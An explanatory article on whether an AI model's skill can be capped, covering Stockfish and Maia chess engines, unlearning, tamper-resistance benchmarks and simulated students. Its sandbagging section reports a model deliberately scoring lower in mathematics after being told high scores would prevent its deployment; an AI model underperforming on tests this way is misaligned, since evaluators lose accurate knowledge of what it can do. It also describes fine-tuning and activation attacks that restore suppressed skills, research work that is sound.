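# Can an AI model's skill be reliably capped at a chosen level?

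## What it means to cap a model's skill

A capability cap is an upper limit that a developer tries to set on how well an AI model performs a given skill. A chess program that beats every human is a poor practice partner for a club player, so many such programs have a setting that weakens their play. A language model that can break into computer networks as well as an expert is dangerous if misused, so its developer may want to keep the public version below that level but still good at ordinary programming. Developers have tried to set caps by training models to underperform or to refuse, erasing knowledge after training, leaving material out of the training data, and putting filters around a finished model. Whether these methods work reliably depends on what the cap has to withstand, which is often left out of claims about caps.

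### How a language model acquires and shows a skill

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, one token at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are typically billions of numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming through this same process, without anyone entering facts or skills by hand. These skills also share the same parameters, which is one reason it is hard to lower one without affecting the others.

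Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a relatively small set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to strengthen particular skills. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific review of the same name, capability gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training (pretraining). A developer who controls only what goes into pretraining therefore can't fully control what the model will be able to do.

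Prompting does not change a model's parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. As the model computes a continuation of the user's text, it produces activations, temporary numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Activations differ for every input and last only while the model is processing that input. Someone who holds a copy of the model can read and alter both the parameters and the activations.

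### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

The same model parameters can produce good or bad answers depending on the prompt. For example, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding as a naturally occurring case of a model not showing an ability it has. A tester who began every question with that introduction would have underestimated those models' skill.

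Greenblatt and colleagues therefore distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations. A capability that a model possesses is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt brings it out, though perhaps not from others.

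One successful prompt can show that a model has a skill, but a claim that the model lacks it covers every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of, and there are far too many to try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible strings of only 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. (With 100,000 possible tokens in each place, there are 10^100 strings.) Most are gibberish, but testers still can't try every reasonable prompt, so the best performance they find by varying prompts is only a lower bound on the best the model can give. A developer who promises to cap a skill needs an upper bound, which this kind of testing can't provide.

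*Elicitation* is any effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. Roger and Greenblatt, in a post about the same research, use the term more narrowly, for getting good average performance out of a model when one can judge the quality of each attempt. Chess games and programming exercises meet this condition because they are easy to mark, so a tester can keep whatever improves the marks. When nobody can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, a low score may reflect the tester's failure to bring out the model's skill as much as the limits of that skill.

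Other definitions of capability are less suited to caps. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. That standard is sensible for someone who wants to depend on a skill. But a low average doesn't show that a cap holds, because a person trying to get past it needs only one prompt that works.

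### Accuracy: does performance land at the chosen level?

Chess has an unusually good scale for this. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. If the player has rating Ra and the opponent Rb, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Suppose a developer wants a program to play at 1500, about the level of an average club player, and tests it against opponents rated 1700. The difference is 200, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, and E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. Over a hundred games the program should collect about 24 points. If it collects 50, it is playing at 1700 and the cap has missed by 200 points.

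A hundred games still gives only a rough measurement of skill. For two evenly matched players who never draw, the score has a standard error of five points out of a hundred, or about 35 rating points. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1500 rating on one chess website may not indicate the same skill as a 1500 rating on another.

Most skills have no such scale. For knowledge, researchers usually report the percentage of right answers on a multiple-choice test, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Much of the work on erasing knowledge aims to bring scores down to the guessing rate, so it provides little evidence on whether a developer can hold a model at, say, 50%. Models with the same score can also differ in what they know. One model at 50% may know only half the answers, while another may know them all but give a random wrong answer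 half the time. A user could ask the second model each question many times, take the most common answer and recover nearly everything.

### Selectivity: do other skills survive?

A developer can always lower a skill by damaging the whole model, so a low score on the target skill proves little by itself. Che and colleagues accounted for this damage when they compared methods for erasing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They took the drop on the target test, subtracted the drop on a weighted average of three general tests, and divided by the difference between the model's original target score and the score from guessing. An unchanged model gets 0, and a model reduced to guessing on the target test with no drop on the general tests gets 1.

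Two cases show why the subtraction is needed. The original model scored 70% on the target test. One method, representation rerouting, reduced that score to 26% and lowered general ability by about one percentage point, which gives (0.44 - 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. Another, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), reduced the target score to 28%, but general ability fell from about 65% to 27%, which gives 0.09.

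The verdict also depends on which other skills are measured. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a released TAR version of the same Meta model on a wider range of tasks than its makers had used. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell moderately, from 65.7 to 55.0. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much further, from 74.4 to 4.8. The model also frequently produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions like "What is microbiology?".

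### Durability: what does the cap hold against?

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the model's weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than it would otherwise be. They urge developers to state which modifications a claim of durability covers, and compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives.

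The same idea, widened to include prompting, can serve as a definition. Let A be a set of methods for raising a model's score at the skill, and let B be a budget, which might count prompts, training examples, hours of expert work or money spent on computation. The cap at level c holds against A within B if

max score(a) ≤ c, over every method a in A that costs no more than B.

A cap can be called reliable only for a specified A and B. It may hold against a member of the public who spends an evening rewording questions, yet fail within minutes against a laboratory that has the weights. Enlarging A or B never lowers the maximum, so a cap that fails against a modest effort also fails against every larger effort that includes it, but a cap that withstands the modest effort may still fail against a larger one.

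The formula takes the maximum because an adversary can keep the best result and throw the rest away. This matters even when the adversary only repeats a single method, because results can vary from run to run. Qi and colleagues reran three fine-tuning tests from the original TAR research five times each, changing only the random seed. The original researchers had reported that two of the three failed completely to restore the erased knowledge and that the other restored it in part, to about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each of the three was above 60%, close to the model's score before the erasure. The published figures were within the range of the reruns, but each came from a single run of a test whose results vary widely, and a determined adversary would run it more than once.

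*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both A and B are specified. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, with 40 trials at different settings for each combination of model and method. It measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, so its results bear on willingness more than on skill. For each combination, the researchers kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models scored as harmful even though tampering had damaged them too badly to be of much use. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for every model, so in terms of the formula, a cap at 0.74 or lower would have failed for all 21 against nine methods with 40 trials each.

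### Kinds of access

The methods open to a person depend mostly on what kind of access that person has. In order of strength there are three.

- **Prompting.** The user can only send text (or images and files) and read what comes back. The developer keeps the weights, can watch the traffic and can add filters. The user may still make thousands of attempts, give the model tools or pay for extra computation.
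- **Fine-tuning through a provider's interface.** The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets to use the altered model without ever holding its weights. The provider can screen the examples and test the result, although Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have produced training data that gets past such screening.
- **Possession of the weights.** The holder, who may have downloaded a published model or stolen a private one, can fine-tune it without supervision, delete parts of it or alter its activations as it runs. Monitoring and outside filters no longer apply, as Qi and colleagues stress, and whatever protection remains has to be in the parameters themselves.

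People with stronger access to a model can normally use the weaker kinds too, which tests sometimes overlook. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper on open-weight models, criticises research on tamper resistance for concentrating on fine-tuning, when people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. If a model resists a month of fine-tuning but shows the capped skill when given an unusual prompt, its cap is weak. The definition of possessing a capability has the opposite gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say it includes capabilities that someone could misuse through prompting but leaves out those that fine-tuning could easily restore. A developer who offers one model at several levels of access has to decide A and B separately for each level.

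### Suppression and removal

Imagine two copies of a model that scored 70% on a four-choice botany test. A developer treats each copy differently, and both now score 25%, the same as guessing. A tester then fine-tunes each copy on ten botany questions with answers, none of them from the test. One copy returns to 70%, while the other stays at 25% and recovers only after training on millions of words of botanical text.

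Ten questions cannot contain the answers to several hundred others, so the knowledge must have been in the first copy's parameters all along. The developer had *suppressed* the skill, meaning that the model stopped showing it but kept what the skill depends on. In the second copy the developer had *removed* the skill, so the model needs nearly as much data and computation to relearn it as it took to learn it originally. Test scores before fine-tuning did not distinguish the two copies, but the amount of data and computation needed for relearning does, and it measures how thoroughly a cap removes a skill.

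Quick recovery of a skill is strong evidence that it was only suppressed, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a better method might have been quicker. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to perform well only when a password is in the prompt and to imitate a weaker model otherwise, so the skill was known to be present. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. A skill that takes hundreds of examples to recover may therefore have been present all along. The researchers add that outside such constructed cases, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability or teaches it again.

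*The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or direct changes to the activations can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. Taken literally, that would count botany as absent both when it returned after ten examples and when it took millions of words. The difference between those two cases may not matter much to a developer who keeps the weights and sells access by prompt alone, provided that no prompt brings the skill out. It is the main concern for a developer who publishes the weights, though even after the skill is removed, someone with enough text and computation can always teach the model botany from the beginning.

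## Chess engines set to play at a chosen rating

A programmer can make a chess program play at a club player's level by weakening a strong engine or by training a neural network to imitate players at that level. Chess is about the easiest case for a capability cap because it has exact rules, billions of recorded games and a rating scale. The scale is a good measure of skill, so poor measurement would not explain a cap that missed its target.

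### Weakening Stockfish

Stockfish is a free engine that plays far better than any human. To choose a move, it tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and scores the resulting positions. It then plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible. It searches first to a depth of one half-move (a move by one side), then two, then three, until its time runs out.

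The simplest way to cap an engine's strength is to cut its search short. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, a page of the engine's documentation, lists commands that stop the search at a given depth, after roughly a given number of positions, or after a given time in milliseconds. With a time limit, the engine plays better on a faster computer, a problem that a limit on positions largely avoids. For this reason, one contributor to the forum thread *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty* compared only engines that limit positions per second. Depth is only a loose limit, because Stockfish abandons most lines before the stated depth and follows some, such as checks, beyond it.

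Under any of these limits, the engine still plays the best move it has found. The Skill Level setting instead makes it play moves that its own search has scored as worse. The setting runs from 0 to 20, which is full strength. Below 20, the engine keeps scores for at least four candidate moves. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it chooses among them at a search depth of 1 plus the skill level, which is depth 1 at level 0 and depth 11 at level 10. The engine may keep searching until its time for the move runs out, but this doesn't change its choice.

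The rule for choosing is short enough to give in full. In the 2025 source code of Stockfish, each candidate's score gets a bonus, and the engine plays the move with the highest total:

bonus = (w × (best − s) + d × r) / 128

Here s is the candidate's score, best is the top candidate's score, and w, the weakness, is 120 minus twice the skill level. The gap between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at the value of one pawn, is d. The engine picks r, a random whole number from 0 to w − 1.

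The term with w closes most of the gap between a bad move and the best one. At level 0, w is 120, so the term closes 120/128 of the gap, or 94%. At level 19, w is 82 and it closes 64%. The random term can then lift a worse move above the best one, but it adds no more than about a pawn, so a candidate can be chosen only if it is less than (w − 1)/(128 − w) pawns behind. This limit is almost 15 pawns at level 0, 3.5 pawns at level 10 and 1.8 pawns at level 19. A queen is traditionally worth nine pawns, so at level 0 the engine can give one away and get nothing in return.

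Most people want to choose a rating rather than a level from 0 to 20, and whole levels turned out to be too far apart. Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish developer, put the step from level 10 to level 11 at about 143 rating points in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019), and changed the code to accept fractions. Two weeks later he added a setting that takes an Elo rating. It now accepts ratings from 1320 to 3190 and converts them into a skill level with a formula in the 2026 code of Stockfish. With e = (rating − 1320)/1870,

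level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.311438

and the code keeps the result between 0 and 19. A rating of 1500 gives level 1.5, 2000 gives 4.2, 2500 gives 6.8 and 3000 gives 13.8. An engine set to 1500 therefore makes its choice after looking just two half-moves ahead.

### Where the rating holds

The setting is accurate under the conditions used to calibrate it. VandeVondele ran a tournament among copies of Stockfish at 17 settings from 1375 to 2837, with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), no copy's measured rating differed from its setting by more than 45 points. For example, the copy set to 1923 measured 1928.5, and the one set to 1558 measured 1521.5. Most of these differences were smaller than the measurement error of about 25 to 52 points.

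The absolute numbers were less certain. VandeVondele fixed the scale by assigning a rating of 2000 to another engine, goldfish, and called this anchoring "a bit weak". A third engine, sungorus, finished about 200 points above goldfish in the tournament, but the gap between them was 300 points on CCRL, a public rating list for engines. The developers have since recalibrated the setting, still on a CCRL scale, using games against various versions of the engine Stash at 120 seconds plus one second per move.

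Human players' ratings come from a different pool than the engine's. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines, writes in the forum post *elo ratings in stockfish* that engine ratings are known to exaggerate differences in human terms. If so, he reasons, weak players should do worse than strong ones against a Stockfish set to their own rating. He asks whether this happens in practice but offers no data.

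The same setting will tend to earn a lower rating in slow games than in fast ones. In the code, an engine set to 1500 chooses its move at depth 2, which an ordinary search in the documentation's example completed after 66 positions and two milliseconds. The engine therefore gains practically nothing from having an hour instead of a minute, while its opponent does gain. At high settings the engine has to search much deeper before choosing, and a very short game may not give it time. Following several candidate moves also slows the search. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that following four moves instead of one lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 199 points in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move.

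Lichess, a free chess website, uses quite different settings for its computer opponents. A forum post on the site lists eight levels, each with a skill level, a depth limit and an approximate rating. Level 5, rated about 1500, uses skill level 7 and depth 5, whereas Stockfish's own formula reaches skill level 7 only at a rating of around 2500. The settings aren't strictly comparable, because Lichess runs a variant of Stockfish and stops the search early, but anyone who copied a number from one system to the other could be off by hundreds of rating points.

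Other engines can miss their set rating by more. Ferdy, in *UCI_Elo*, another forum post, collected engines with a rating setting, set them all to 2300 and played them against each other at one minute plus one second per move. One engine, Fruit Reloaded, came out at 2945 and another, Cheng, at 3188. Each played only 102 games, but the error margins of about 140 and 170 points are much too small to explain the gaps. A rating setting is a programmer's estimate, and somebody has to check it against the opponents the engine will face.

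The person running the engine can turn off any of these caps with a single command, and the strength limits are off by default. The evaluation network and the search code are the same at 1320 as at full strength, so the cap suppresses the skill without removing it. Stockfish was still using the same code in July 2026, when, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), a developer fixed a bug that could crash the limited engine or make it return no legal move in some endgames. Visitors to a chess website can't send commands to its copy of Stockfish, so the cap holds for them as long as the site keeps control of the settings, though they can download the full-strength engine for free.

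### Two players rated 1500

Two players can both be correctly rated at about 1500 and still be different kinds of player. Each would score about 24 points in a hundred games against opponents rated 1700.

One player makes small errors throughout the game. Its expected score starts at 50%. It loses an average of 1.65 percentage points of winning chances per move, while its opponent loses 1. After 40 moves each, the player has lost a net 40 × 0.65 = 26 points, which lowers its expected score to 24%.

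The other player makes perfect moves except for an occasional blunder that loses the game at once. Without blunders it would beat a 1700-rated opponent every time, so to score 24% it must get through 40 moves without a blunder in 24% of games. If q is the chance of a blunder on each move, (1 − q)^40 = 0.24, so q is about 0.035, or roughly one move in 29. On its other moves, the player is better than the world champion.

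The blundering player and the steady player can have the same rating but perform very differently on a shorter task. In a position that takes ten perfect moves to win, the blundering player, who has a 96.5% chance of playing each move perfectly, succeeds 0.965^10, or 70%, of the time. With three attempts, it succeeds at least once 97% of the time. The steady player hardly ever succeeds. Someone who wants a pleasant opponent may be happy with either player. But if the cap is meant to keep expert-level work out of a user's hands, the blundering player fails, since the user can keep the attempts that worked.

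Stockfish's Skill Level produces some errors of this second kind, including in positions where people rarely go wrong. Suppose the opponent has just captured the engine's queen, the engine can recapture, and its search scores each of the other three candidate moves nine pawns lower. The formula picks one of those other moves nearly one time in five at a setting of 1320, about one time in thirty at 1500, and never above roughly 1620. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that human moves became easier to predict as the gap between the best move and the next best grew. They point out that the only good move is often an obvious one, such as a recapture.

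The same study tested whether an engine with a limited search depth plays like a weak human. The researchers took 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They excluded the first ten half-moves and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions per band. They counted how often each engine chose the move the human had played.

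In one study, Stockfish limited to search depths from 1 to 15 matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Reducing the depth did not make it play more like a weak player. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the depth-15 version was the best or nearly the best predictor at almost all levels, including for players much weaker than itself. Depth 5 did worse than depth 1. The study limited only depth and did not test Stockfish's Skill Level setting, whose random element seems unlikely to improve prediction.

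McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose neural network learns by playing against itself. Snapshots from early in its training are weaker, so they offer another way to get an engine of chosen strength. A half-trained snapshot loses as often as some human players do, but it makes different mistakes. The best snapshot matched 46% of human moves, and each one predicted players of all levels about equally well. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

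### Learning from weaker players

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, a network based on Leela's design, and trained it to predict the move a human would make. They trained nine models, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia was weak because its training rewarded it for predicting a club player's mistakes as much as that player's good moves. A shortage of data was not the cause, since 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

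Maia chooses its move in a single pass through the network, without searching. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, while showing it the previous six moves by each side raised it by about 3. The nine models correctly predicted between 46% and 53% of moves in the rating bands they had trained on. Each model did best on players close to its own band and gradually worse on players further away. Neither Stockfish nor Leela had shown this pattern. Accuracy usually peaked one band above the model's training band. For instance, the model trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 was best at predicting those rated 1200 to 1299.

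The nine original Maia models, one for each rating band, don't consistently show how people improve. In a given position, the model for one band might find the right move, the next one up might blunder, and the one after that might get it right again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that receives both players' ratings as inputs. The network sorts ratings into 11 categories, turns each category into a list of learned numbers, and uses these to change which features of the position it attends to. In a random sample of positions, the probability given to the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of cases for the original models, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

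Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves on Tang and colleagues' own test, averaged over three groups of players, against 51.4% for the best single Maia model and 40.4% for Stockfish at depth 15. Figures from different test sets can't be compared directly, because some games are easier to predict than others. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several systems on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

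| System | How it takes account of rating | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nine models, using the one nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One model with rating categories | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | One model with rating as a continuous input | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | The same model plus an adaptive search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | One model with rating as a continuous input | 57.1% |

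Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues' own model, represents any rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. A rating of 1500 is 70% the first list and 30% the second. Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions as input, which raised its accuracy considerably. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain.

In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) went back to a separate model for each 100-point rating band, arguing that this gives sharper calibration at each level. The models also receive the players' remaining time. They predicted moves better than Maia-2 in every band, and according to the abstract, their accuracy falls between that of the small and middle-sized versions of Maia-3. They matched 51.1% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 55.3% by those rated between 1400 and 1500, so beginners seem harder to copy.

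Time pressure accounts for some of what Maia-3 still misses. Monroe and colleagues left moves made in time trouble out of its training. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model of the same size that takes the clock into account. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were critically short of time. Part of that comparison covers conditions Maia-3 wasn't trained for, but the new model was slightly ahead even under the conditions Maia-3 was trained for. A player's skill evidently varies even within one game, and a model given only the player's rating will miss some of that variation.

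### Predicting moves and matching strength

A model can predict a player's moves well and still be much stronger than that player. Suppose 100 players rated 1100 face the same position. Forty find the right move, and 15 make each of four different mistakes. A model that always plays the most common human move will play the right move every time. It matches 40% of the players, which is the most any single move can match, but it plays the position better than the other 60%.

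Players at the same level make different mistakes, so an engine that always chooses their most common move makes only the mistakes that most of them share. Over a whole game, the mistakes it avoids add up. Maia chooses its moves this way, and the notes its developers published with the code warn users that each model is therefore stronger than the players it learned from. On Lichess, where people can play against Maia bots, the one trained on the 1100 band has held ratings several hundred points above that band. The model fails as a cap at 1100, even though it is good at predicting what 1100-rated players do.

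The model could instead pick moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities. In the imaginary position, it would then find the right move 40% of the time, as often as the players do. But it would match a given player's move only 0.40² + 4 × 0.15² of the time, or 25%. Picking moves this way gives the right strength but a worse prediction score, so a move-matching figure of 57% is by itself a poor guide to how strong an imitator will be.

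Programmers can use a setting called temperature to move between these two ways of choosing. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the probability of the right move in the example rises from 40% to 64%, and as T approaches zero, it approaches 100%.

*Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed that a model can play chess better than the players whose games it was trained on. The researchers trained language-model-style networks on written records of games, using only players rated up to a chosen maximum. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but this advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, low temperature makes it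 possible for a model to outperform these players, because it acts like a majority vote among many players who make mistakes in different places.

A model trained on players rated up to 1500, however, did not clearly surpass them, which Zhang and co-authors attribute to a lack of diversity in that data. A vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make. Still, a developer who excludes all expert games and expects the model to play no better than the games it was trained on could be wrong by as much as 500 rating points, and a user may only need to change the temperature setting to get the stronger play.

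Imitators can also play worse than the people they imitate, particularly strong players, who work out long sequences of moves that a single pass through a network may miss. Allie, the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), addresses this by searching more the longer its network predicts a human would think in a position. The network learns from records of human games that include how long players thought and when they resigned.

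In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. By the Elo formula, a player 49 points weaker than an opponent can expect to score 43 points in 100 games, and a match of that length would often fail to show the difference. A version with a conventional search matched its opponents' strength much less closely. So did the version without search, although it predicted human moves almost as well (55.7% of them, against 55.9% for Allie with its search). Allie's gap could be larger than average at particular ratings, but of the methods covered here, it comes closest to playing at a chosen human level across a wide range.

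### What a low setting leaves in the network

Anyone who can run Maia-2 or Maia-3 can enter a higher rating, just as a Stockfish user can change the Elo setting. The parameters stay the same when the rating changes, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses this property of Maia-3 to study how its processing changes as the rating goes up. The model therefore still has the skill at a low rating, but it is less clear whether the skill is present in the network's activations while the model plays as a beginner, or whether the low rating stops the network from working out what a good player would notice.

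In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect 172 chess concepts such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 played as a beginner and left a piece to be captured, the probes could still detect the threat in its activations.

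The researchers next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns activations into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters. At ratings below 1200, the model then found the best move in 82.8% of the selected positions, up from 14.4%. When the researchers instead strengthened certain features in the activations, without changing any parameters, the rate was 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened randomly chosen features.

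These figures don't translate into a rating gain over whole games, because they come from positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting and because Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept. They do show that most of the information needed for the better move was available just before the model chose the worse one. This is a very shallow form of suppression, even though the model learned weak and strong play together and nobody added the suppression afterwards.

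*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a similar result for a model with no rating input, which was trained to predict the next character in written records of games. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill from their moves, since that helps to predict what they will do next. Karvonen extracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to higher skill and added it while the model played, which raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. A model like this will continue a badly played game badly, because weak moves are the most likely continuation, so its results in such games are weak evidence of how well it can play.

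The original Maia models are harder to strengthen. The 1100 model was trained only on games between players in that rating band, so it has no higher setting to select. But it also predicts who will win, and a user could add a search that uses those predictions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried a small search and found that it made the predictions of human moves worse, but they did not report its effect on playing strength. A user could also train the network further on strong games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not measure how many games that would take, but Leela's training from scratch, which took 12 million games, gives a rough upper limit.

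## Language models trained to underperform

Maia-3 learned every level of chess from games labelled with the players' ratings. Hardly any of the text that language models learn from has such labels, so a developer who wants a model to perform at a chosen level has to get weaker answers another way. The developer can ask for them in the prompt, make some right answers wrong, mix in a weaker model's predictions, or fine-tune the model to imitate a weaker one. All four methods leave the stronger skill in place, but they differ in how close they come to the intended level and how much work it takes to recover the skill.

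### Asking for a lower score

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or by its developer. Language models will do it on request. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. The model got such questions wrong, but answered them readily under control instructions. In another experiment, researchers told a model that scoring above 50% in mathematics would prevent its deployment. It scored lower than it had without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

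Much of the evidence on whether models can perform at a chosen level comes from education, where researchers want simulated students for testing exam questions and training teachers. They can check how close a model comes to the intended level by comparing its answers with those of real pupils.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils to 750 reading-comprehension questions. The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right. The researchers told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who might not always be correct, but the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%. Translating the whole prompt into Norwegian barely changed the scores of the two models tested that way.

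Balog and Bakken then gave the same two models a target score. The prompt described a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right, or roughly 65–70%. Llama-3.3-70B's result barely changed, missing the pupils' average by 27.7 percentage points, compared with 27.9 before. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the average.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, measured ability on a scale much like the one for chess. Under the Rasch model, which is common in educational testing, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

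P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

This is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. Srivatsa and colleagues set the average student's ability at zero and converted each model's ability into a percentile. They then asked 11 models to answer 489 American test questions as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12 would. A model that did this perfectly would score at the 50th percentile.

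| Model | Test | Percentile when answering normally | Percentile as an "average student" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Grade 12 reading | 83.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Grade 4 maths | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Grade 8 maths | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grade 4 reading | 98.2 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | Grade 8 maths | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Grade 12 maths | 48.6 | 66.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B fell by about 3.7 units of ability, or about 650 Elo points, but a little over half that drop would have put it on target. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the target in one grade and fell far below it in another. Across the six combinations of subject and grade, the models' average distance from the 50th percentile was 25 to 42 percentile points when they answered normally and 15 to 31 when they played the student. No pairing of model and prompt worked in every case. The most elaborate prompt, which had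 the model first consider whether an average student would get the question right, moved scores the most but did not always bring them closest to the target. Two models tuned for teaching did no better than general ones.

These models are older and mostly small, but Balog and Bakken's 2026 results suggest that greater ability doesn't make a model better at underperforming. Of their six models, the one that scored highest when answering as a fifth-grader was also among the most capable.

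### Which answers to spoil

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions correctly and must score 50%. Out of 1,000 questions it knows 900, and it has to get 400 of those wrong, which is 44% of what it knows. In general, a model with accuracy a and target t has to spoil a share

(a − t)/a

of its right answers. The model therefore needs a good estimate of its own accuracy. If it believes it can answer only 80%, it will spoil 37.5% of its right answers and score 56%. It also can't keep a running count when each question arrives in a separate conversation.

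The formula doesn't specify which answers to spoil. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 500 are hard, and the model knows all the easy ones and 400 of the hard ones. If it spoils 44% of its right answers at random, it gets about 278 easy questions and 222 hard ones right, for a total of 500. If it answers every easy question correctly and fails every hard one, it also scores 500. A real learner usually falls between these two patterns. Under the Rasch model, a student of ability 0 correctly answers 73% of easy questions of difficulty −1 and 27% of hard questions of difficulty +1.

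| How the test-taker reaches 50% | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Score on a new test with 80% hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils right answers at random | 56% | 44% | 47% |
| Fails all the hard questions | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Rasch student of ability 0 | 73% | 27% | 36% |

Random spoiling is a poor cap if the developer is mainly worried about hard questions, because the model still correctly answers more than half of the hard ones it knows. Like the blundering chess player's errors, it is also easy to get around by trying again. If the model decides afresh each time whether to spoil its answer, five attempts will include the right answer for 98% of the questions it knows, and taking the most common answer over enough attempts brings the score back to about 90%.

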